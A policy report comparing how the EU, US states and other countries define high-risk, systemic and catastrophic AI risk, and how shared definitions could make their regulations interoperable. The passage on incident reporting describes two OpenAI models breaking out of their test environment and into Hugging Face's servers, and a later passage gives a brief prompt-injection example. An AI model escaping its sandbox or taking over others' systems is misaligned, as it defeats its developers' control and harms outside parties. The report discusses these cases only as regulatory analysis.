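# Shared definitions of extreme and systemic AI risk, and how they could make national regulations interoperable

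## What a legal definition of AI risk does, and what interoperability means

Several governments now regulate artificial intelligence that could do harm on a very large scale. The European Union has its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have state laws on the most capable models. South Korea and China also have rules. These rules use defined terms, such as "high-risk", "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk", and the duties attached to a term apply only to the models, uses and events that meet its definition. Because the definitions differ, the same model can be subject to heavy duties in one place and none in another.

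Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and sells it in Paris and San Francisco. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model with systemic risk. According to *AI Act overview* (2024), the company must then evaluate the model, test it against hostile use, track and report serious incidents, and protect it from intruders. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their capabilities. This model used half that many, so the company has no obligations for it under SB 53.

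Models below California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations are common. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released in 2026 fell below that number, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The difference has already affected whether an incident had to be reported. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though similar ones in future may not be. SB 53 did not cover it,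 according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish attributes this to the law's compute threshold. The wording of SB 53 suggests that a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not have been reportable even if the law had covered the models, since most of the incidents it makes reportable involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations.

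### Models and training compute

This report uses "extreme risk" to mean AI risks of mass harm, whatever a given law calls them. Laws on extreme risk are mostly about general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. For example, the same model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Californian law uses a similar term, "foundation model", for a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

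A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Because "most capable" is hard to apply in court, legislators have looked for something they can count, and several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas chip speed is measured in operations per second. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days.

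A legal definition must also specify which training counts toward the total. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. SB 53 counts both stages and any later fine-tuning. Anthropic's figures also include the second stage, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so its models appear to fall below California's threshold under the state's own counting method.

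Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can work it out before training begins, but its value as a sign of danger is less certain. Under a recital of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. McCandlish argues that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, which would make any fixed compute threshold a weaker predictor each year.

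### The parts of a definition

Five parts of a definition do most of the work, and two laws can agree on some of them while differing on the rest.

The harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage needed to meet the definition. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion, from a single incident (archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's definition of systemic risk gives no figure and refers to "significant impact". Besides casualties and money, *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, lists geographic scale, reversibility and the potential to recur as ways to measure harm, and notes that psychological and reputational harms are hard to quantify.

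A risk pathway is a way the model must cause harm for that harm to count under the legal definition. California lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of its developer's or user's control. This list narrows the law considerably. For example, if users lost two billion dollars by following a model's honest but bad advice, the loss would pass the harm threshold but wouldn't qualify, because bad advice is not on the list.

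Every law must also specify which models or uses it covers. SB 53 sets its scope by training compute, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Other rules base their scope on a system's purpose.

A legal definition also specifies the event that triggers a duty, which may be training a model, putting it on the market, or an accident. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model, and a separate report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". The AI Act uses the term "serious incident", which includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Some frameworks also cover near misses. The OECD's proposed vocabulary, for example, separates an "incident", in which harm has occurred, from a "hazard", which could plausibly lead to one.

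Finally, somebody has to decide whether a model meets the definition. The European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. SB 53 gives no agency that power, so the developer compares its own training compute with the statute's threshold. Outsiders can rarely check the result, because the leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, as it instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

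### Three families of terms

The terms in use fall into three families, according to what the law classifies.

| | High-risk | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law classifies | The use of an AI system | A general-purpose model | An outcome to which a model might contribute |
| What meets the definition | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, with wide reach or effects | Mass casualties or very large property damage, by a listed route |
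| Typical case | Software that ranks job applicants | The model behind a leading chatbot | Expert help with a biological weapon |
| Where the term appears | EU AI Act; South Korea, as "high-impact" | EU AI Act | California, New York |

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk by its use, regardless of how much compute is behind it. According to INNOQ's *Article Browser*, a system qualifies under Article 6 if it is a safety component of a product that needs an EU conformity assessment, or if its use is listed in an annex that the Commission can amend. The provider of a listed system may still show that the system poses no significant risk.

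The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for harm that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on those models. In banking, the same phrase refers instead to the breakdown of a whole financial system. The American term, "catastrophic risk", is defined first by the outcome and then by the model's role in causing it.

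The three families describe different kinds of risk, rather than levels of severity rising from high-risk to catastrophic. A hiring tool that runs on a small, old model is high-risk in the EU and will never pose systemic risk, however much it harms applicants. One product can also belong to two families at once. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some autonomy) may be high-risk because of its use while its underlying model is designated as posing systemic risk, as the European Commission explains in its guidance on agents. Both sets of duties then apply, often to different companies.

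California's catastrophic risk and the EU's systemic risk also differ in more than scale. Serious injury to 51 people in one town could meet California's harm threshold. Systemic risk in the EU includes damage to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, which need not injure anyone. "High-risk", "systemic" and "catastrophic" are not cut-off points on a single scale, although the AI Act's general definition of risk, probability combined with severity, could in principle provide one. A translator who matched "high-risk" in one country's law with "catastrophic" in another's would therefore be equating a kind of use with a kind of disaster.

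### Interoperability and its degrees

Legal regimes are interoperable when work done to comply with one counts, wholly or partly, toward compliance with another. The OECD post uses "interoperability" more loosely, to mean common reference points that leave each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents it will address. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a draft discussion paper, describes a balance between global integration and "domestic regulatory autonomy". Neither version requires identical rules. Interoperability has four degrees in practice, which differ in how much a government gives up.

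A crosswalk, the least demanding form of interoperability, is a table that matches the terms or requirements of one framework to those of another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how an organisation's work under one framework can help to meet the other. In May 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), published a crosswalk between its guidance on generative AI and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. It matches four separate American actions on the division of roles between people and AI to the same Singaporean item, "Accountability 9.1.1", without indicating how close each match is. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* had given the Singaporean government's view that an earlier crosswalk of this kind "achieved" interoperability between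 the two countries' frameworks. That is a generous description, because a crosswalk saves a compliance team some reading but does not oblige any regulator to accept paperwork prepared under the other country's framework.

An equivalence clause obliges an authority to accept compliance with another authority's comparable rule as compliance with its own. California's SB 53 has one for incident reports. If the state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. If the developer then breaches the federal rule, it also breaches California law. The clause covers only federal rules, so a report filed with the EU would not count.

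Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions agree to accept each other's tests or approvals even though their rules differ. For instance, a laboratory in Seoul might certify a medical AI system under Korean rules, and the EU would admit the product based on that certificate. Korea would do the same for products certified in the EU. Mutual recognition for AI was still largely an aspiration in October 2025, when *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) criticized certification schemes that were incompatible and had no recognition agreements between them.

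Harmonisation means making the rules themselves the same. Article 1 of the AI Act, in the copy held by AGORA, lays down "harmonised rules" for placing AI systems on the market in the EU. Governments can also harmonise by copying one another's laws. California, New York and Illinois have no treaty with one another, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls their frontier laws "substantially harmonized" and predicts that they will serve as a national standard in practice.

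### What governments gain, and where it stops

The most familiar argument for interoperability is cost. In *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that interoperable frameworks could raise cross-border AI services by 11 to 44% a year. They also argue that incoherent rules burden small firms most. The estimate's range is wide, and it covers AI services in general. The argument about small firms applies less to frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with over half a billion dollars in revenue. It is more persuasive for rules on high-risk systems, where a ten-person company selling hiring software may face several regimes at once.

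For extreme risks, the better argument for shared definitions is that they let regulators pool evidence. Serious events are rare, so any one regulator will see few of them. California is due to publish anonymised summaries of its incident reports from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Because the two states define a critical safety incident in the same words, an analyst could combine their figures after removing duplicates. Adding the EU's serious incidents would produce a total with no clear meaning, because the EU category includes rights violations that neither state counts.

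Shared terms would also help governments respond together. A model that escapes its developer's control can do damage in several countries within hours, and officials who receive a warning need to know what kind of event it describes. On Herbosch's reading, European authorities were entitled to a report about a Californian company's models after the Hugging Face break-in, but California could not demand the same report.

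But jurisdictions that share a definition can still impose different duties, as American states do. California and New York use the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Yet a developer has 15 days from discovery to report an incident in California, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote New York's law, allows 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe one occurred. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* therefore describes New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as "another unique state standard". Illinois followed the same model but added duties that neither of the other states has, including third-party audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate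 Frontier AI*. A developer can use one risk assessment in all three states, but it still has to meet New York's shorter reporting deadline and hire an auditor for Illinois.

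## Why high-risk AI means different things in different jurisdictions

The term "high-risk" classifies AI by its use, so two governments can adopt it and apply it to different uses. Recruitment software is a good test case because most regimes deal with it in some way. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores job applications against the job description and gives a recruiter a list of the five best candidates, which the recruiter is free to ignore. The EU classifies this tool as high-risk. Colorado covers it under a law that no longer uses the term "high-risk", South Korea names hiring in its definition of "high-impact" AI, and Japan has no special category for it.

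### The EU's two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out both routes to high-risk status. Under the first, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. Annex I lists these laws, which cover goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

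The EU narrowed this route in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act. Its recitals say the old definition of "safety component" risked extending the category further than the risk justified. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or quality control don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. For example, the category would normally exclude lift software that only shortens waiting times, but it would include software that detects a person caught in the doors.

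The second route is a list of stand-alone uses in Annex III. It covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, with a system's intended purpose alone determining whether it is included. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Commission gives an example that closely resembles the tool above, in which software matches CVs to a job description and names the "top 5 candidates", while recruiters keep the right to override it.

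A provider can still take a listed system out of the high-risk category by showing that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. For example, converting CVs into a standard file format is preparatory work, but scoring them is not.

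The Commission's draft rules out any separate inquiry into how dangerous the system is. Classification is therefore mostly a matter of fitting a description.

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their performance at work. The ranking tool does this, so it is not exempt. The vendor also could not avoid the rules by splitting the product into a document reader, a scorer and a display, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

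The provider first judges whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before sale, register the system and give the documents to a national authority on request. The Commission's guidance on this was due by February 2, 2026, but the draft appeared only on May 19. The draft is not binding, and the target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

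The Commission can also change the Annex III list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It may add a use only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require amending the AI Act itself. Either the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block a delegated act within three months, and can extend that period by another three (Article 97, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Either can also revoke the Commission's power to change the list.

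### Dates after the digital omnibus

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. Those for uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own later decision that the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected that and set fixed dates.

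The rules will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Cuatrecasas explains that once one unit of a given type and model is lawfully on the market, the provider may keep selling units of the same design. A vendor that launched the ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling it throughout 2028 without a conformity assessment.

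This makes it important to know when two versions of a system are the same. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) argues that the AI Act contains no test an auditor could use to decide whether two stand-alone systems existing at the same time count as one. The paper is mainly about conformity assessment, but the gap would also affect the grace period. Vendors may retrain hiring software for each client, and it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change in design.

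### Colorado's consequential decisions

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state, but it never took effect. The law defined "high-risk" systems as those that made a consequential decision about a person or were a "substantial factor" in one, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Developers and users of these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. On April 27, a federal court blocked enforcement while a lawsuit was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

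On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

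Colorado's new law applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* lists the areas these decisions cover: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. It can do this by ranking or scoring, for example, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

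Colorado's test depends on how a system is used in an actual decision, so the same product could be covered at an employer that relies on its rankings but not at one that ignores them. An EU vendor can work out its position once for every customer, because the EU's test depends on what the provider intended before sale.

Colorado's replacement law imposes lighter duties than the original. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and no longer requires annual impact assessments. Companies must still keep records and give notices. If a covered tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role to the applicant, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. The applicant can then request human review and reconsideration, as Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and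 Replacement* describes.

### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, defines "high-impact AI" in Article 2 as systems that operate in a listed area and can significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. They also include judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening. The government can add areas by presidential decree, whereas the European Commission cannot add to the eight areas in the EU AI Act.

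A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. If the system qualifies, the company must plan how to manage risks, explain results, protect users and have people supervise the system. (The act has separate safety duties for models above a compute threshold.) A company that breaks these duties first receives a corrective order, and the fine for ignoring it is at most 30 million won, or around $20,000. The ministry promised at least a year without fines.

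The Korean act distinguishes a "user", who receives an AI product or service, from an "affected person", whose life, safety or rights it affects. With the ranking tool, the user appears to be the employer and the affected person is the applicant. The act requires advance notice to users, but for affected persons it sets out only a general principle that they should be able to get a meaningful explanation where technically and reasonably possible. A rejected applicant in Seoul may therefore learn less about the tool than one in Denver, even though the Korean act names hiring and has the more demanding label.

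### Vietnam, Brazil and Japan

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 1, 2026, sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems are those that could significantly damage life, health, lawful rights, national or public interests, or national security. The law leaves the list of these systems to the Prime Minister, so the ranking tool's status depends on what that list includes.

Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. The version its Senate passed in December 2024 lists recruiting, screening and evaluating job candidates among its high-risk uses. It would require an impact assessment and give applicants the right to receive an explanation of a decision, contest it and have a person review it.

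Japan has avoided binding risk classes. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use, with no high-risk tier or fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance to the companies responsible. An employer that uses the ranking tool in Tokyo must still obey general laws, such as the equal-opportunity law, which forbids sex discrimination in recruitment whether a person or a program produces the shortlist.

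### The ranking tool in each jurisdiction

| | Covered as a special category? | By which words | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | "Recruitment or selection of natural persons" | From December 2027, risk management, checks on training data, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment |
| Colorado | Yes, if it affects the outcome | "Materially influence a consequential decision" | From January 2027, notices, records, an explanation after rejection and human review |
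| South Korea | Probably | Hiring, as an example of a judgment with a major effect on rights and obligations | Risk-management and explanation plans, notice to users, human supervision |
| Vietnam | Depends on the Prime Minister's list | Significant damage to lawful rights and interests | If listed, a conformity assessment and risk controls |
| Brazil (Senate bill) | Yes | Recruitment, screening and evaluation of candidates | Impact assessment; rights to explanation, challenge and human review |
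| Japan | No | None | General employment and privacy law |

If Colorado's law starts on time, an applicant in Denver will have rights against the tool eleven months before the AI Act's high-risk rules protect one in Paris. The Paris applicant has some protection in the meantime, because EU data-protection law already restricts significant decisions that are fully automated. The AI Act will also apply to the Denver vendor if it sells in Paris, because the Act covers providers wherever they are established, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

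The recruiter's freedom to ignore the list matters only in some regimes. In the EU it makes no difference, since the Commission's draft treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status. Colorado has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews, but the law firm ZwillGen thinks an employer might escape the law if its reviewer examined every output and the material behind it, then judged independently. California's privacy regulations exclude tools whose output receives meaningful human review. Korean officials have also given weight to whether a person makes the final decision, which is why the table has "probably" for Korea.

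Small changes to the tool can also lead the EU and Colorado to treat it differently. If it ranked freelance plumbers on a website, the EU would still classify it as high-risk, because Annex III includes access to self-employment. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers job opportunities that may create "an employer-employee relationship", and a household hiring a plumber for an afternoon does not normally create one. A tool that chose which people saw a job advertisement would also usually be high-risk in the EU, but Colorado excludes advertising from its definition of a consequential decision.

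An employer might also paste job applications into a general chatbot instead of using a specialist tool. If the chatbot's provider never intended it for recruitment, the provider has not supplied a high-risk system. But under Article 25 of the AI Act, an employer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties, even if the employer is a small firm that wrote none of the software.

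The penalties are hard to compare. Colorado's attorney general alone enforces the new law and can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, an employer that failed to notify 1,000 applicants could owe $20 million, far more than Korea's maximum fine.

### Where the differences come from

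The EU wrote its rules as product-safety law. The omnibus, like most of the AI Act, rests on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the Union harmonise national laws so that goods and services can circulate in a single market. Under existing European product law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, has it assessed and then sells it across the Union. The AI Act treats software the same way, which is why intended purpose matters so much. A hiring tool that causes no physical injury appears in the same category as a faulty medical device because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data and forbids discrimination. Article 6 of the Act therefore puts fundamental rights beside health and safety.

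Colorado started from consumer and anti-discrimination law. Its new rules replace part of the state's consumer protection statute, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes, and define "consumer" to include a job applicant. The explanation they require after a rejection resembles the notice that American lenders have long had to give people they refuse. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments and not private employers, so protection against a biased private recruiter must come from statutes such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Like those statutes, Colorado's law focuses on decisions about people.

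South Korea and Japan put promoting industry first. The full name of Korea's act lists the development of AI before the establishment of trust, and the ministry that confirms whether a system is high-impact is also responsible for helping the industry grow. This priority may explain the act's small fines and grace period, though Korea's constitution also influenced the act, since its definition of high-impact AI refers to fundamental rights. Vietnam's law also supports domestic industry, but its definition of high-risk AI includes damage to national interests and security, which the EU's test of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights leaves out.

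Existing regulators also shape the categories. The omnibus moved machinery, which already had its own safety law, out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Other industries may get partial relief where their own safety laws protect people at least as well. Japan relies almost entirely on its existing authorities. A country with strong sector regulators has less need for a general high-risk class, so lacking one does not mean its citizens are unprotected.

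### Have risk tiers spread worldwide?

The regimes above only partly support the common claim that the EU's risk tiers are a template the rest of the world has copied. South Korea and Vietnam have enacted special categories for AI with serious effects, and Brazil's Senate has voted for one. But Colorado abandoned its version before it took effect, and Japan chose not to have one. In early December 2026, the South Korean and Vietnamese laws were already in force, while the EU was not yet applying its high-risk duties.

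Wider evidence supports this, though it concerns general-purpose AI and not high-risk uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in the EU and nineteen other places that host no frontier developer. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of the four subjects studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting). Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and four in five of the bodies responsible had mandates older than the rules on general-purpose AI. The European approach would therefore look much more widespread in a survey of strategies and guidelines than in a survey of enforceable duties.

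Commercial pressure may not close the gap either. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only its accompanying documents. A vendor of hiring software, for example, could prepare full EU documentation for customers in Paris and send customers in Tokyo a short manual. By contrast, when the EU's data-protection law took effect, many firms rebuilt their systems and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets.

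The claim is also flawed because a law's label doesn't show which criteria it uses. Vietnam uses the EU's label, "high-risk", but its definition includes harms that the EU's does not, and its Prime Minister controls the list. Korea uses a different label, yet its list overlaps heavily with the EU's Annex III in hiring, credit, education and energy supply. Brazil's bill adopts both the EU's label and much of its list.

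Colorado's new law is the clearest example of similar criteria with different terminology. The statute avoids the term "artificial intelligence", according to the National Law Review, and no longer regulates "high-risk" systems. But it excludes narrow procedural tasks and applies a test of whether a tool materially influences a decision, and both criteria closely resemble ones in Article 6 of the EU's AI Act. It is uncertain whether Colorado's drafters borrowed them from the EU, but the effect on vendors is the same either way. A crosswalk based on labels would pair the EU with Vietnam and omit Colorado. Matching by criteria would instead pair the EU with Colorado for software that ranks applicants for salaried jobs, but not for tools involving freelancers or targeted advertisements.

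## How the European Union defines systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the danger that a whole system breaks down. The EU has since used it in two laws on digital technology, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, with a new meaning each time. In the AI Act, the definition determines which risks the developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce.

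### From banks to online platforms

Economists use the term "systemic risk" for the danger that losses will spread through the links between banks. When a bank fails because of bad loans, its owners lose their money, but if it also can't repay what it owes other banks, some of those may fail too. A widely cited definition by Kaufman and Scott is the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this definition to research on the bank runs of the 1930s.

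EU financial law adopted its own definition of systemic risk after the 2008 crisis. The 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, defines it as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The definition therefore covers only financial disruptions that could do serious damage outside the financial system.

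The Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, applied the term to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA doesn't define systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four kinds of risk that these companies must assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security
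- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being

A risk can be systemic under this list even if no system is close to collapse. For example, false claims about where to vote could qualify even if the platform carrying them works perfectly. "Systemic" here refers mainly to how far and how fast a harm spreads among users. The list is also open-ended, which makes the law flexible, but critics cited by Hacker and colleagues object that this lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what the term means.

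### Article 3(65), clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's website, defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, have "a significant impact on the Union market", and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The July 2026 omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed other definitions in Article 3 but not this one.

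Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a more advanced model. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target, because a model could stop qualifying when a rival overtakes it, even though its users and dangers haven't changed. If progress stalled and thirty models performed about equally well, it would also be unclear which were the "most advanced". The Act's presumption based on training compute reduces the first problem, because a model's training compute stays the same as it ages.

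The words **"specific to"** cause the most difficulty. Hacker and colleagues describe three ways to read them, which lead to very different conclusions about the risk of cyberattacks.

Under the strictest reading, a risk counts as systemic only if its whole category is exclusive to the most advanced models. Cyberattacks would not count, because older models can also help with them. Neither would disinformation or bioterrorism, so the definition would cover very little.

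On a more moderate reading, a risk is specific to advanced models if they make it significantly larger, since the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose an older model gives an amateur a 2% chance of breaking into a power company's network, and the newest model gives the same person a 20% chance. The risk would qualify. If both models gave the amateur a 20% chance, it would not, although the power company would be in just as much danger.

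On the loosest reading of the definition, the most advanced models must have the capability, but other models may have it too. Writing fluent text would then qualify, so the definition would cover hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased answers.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but conclude that comparing risk levels is the correct reading of the current law. In its guidelines, the Commission assumes that high-impact capabilities are more than the ability to generate text or images. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law, also supports their reading by describing systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach".

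To count as systemic, a risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Read literally, the definition covers harm to people's rights only if that harm also significantly affects the market. A pandemic that began with a model's help would easily meet this condition, but it is less clear whether a model that defamed thousands of private individuals would.

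The Act's legal basis, the EU treaty's single-market article (Article 114), could explain the market test, although the DSA rests on the same article and has no such test. Hacker and colleagues suggest reading "market" broadly, as a space that EU law has built and that includes the rights that law protects, and eventually deleting the test. Like the definition in the 2010 financial regulation, the AI Act's definition refers to the internal market, but it leaves out the disruption of a system.

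The AI Act's definition covers risks that spread down the value chain, from a model to the products built on it, whereas the DSA covers risks that spread from one user to another. Suppose 300 companies build products on one model, including coding assistants and software for writing medical notes. If the model has a flaw that lets instructions hidden in a web page take control of it, all 300 products may inherit the flaw. A flaw in the developer's own chat app that did not affect the underlying model would probably not meet the AI Act's definition, even if the app had 100 million users.

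It is also disputed whether a model must meet all of this definition before its developer owes any duties. Article 51 appears to classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities alone. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, since otherwise the law would cover a highly capable model whose near-perfect safeguards made it harmless. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* supports the first reading. It treats a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The quoted words would even cover a very popular model of ordinary ability, which is hard to reconcile with the words "specific to" in the definition.

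### The risks in the Code of Practice

Article 3(65) gives developers a test for systemic risk but doesn't list specific risks. The Act's examples, listed on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, the spread of false or discriminatory content, and a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city or community. The chain reaction example is the closest the Act comes to the financial meaning of "systemic risk".

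The working list is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide for developers that the Commission released on July 10, 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and not to the AI systems that other companies build on them. The code names four "specified systemic risks" that every company signing this chapter has to assess:

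- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct a model or shut it down
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

A signatory must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, describes the first step as compiling a list from five broad types of risk. These are the same five as in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company considers where each risk might come from, including the model's capabilities and its "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. It then checks the risk against the three conditions in Article 3(65). Six further characteristics count in favour of treating a risk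 as systemic:

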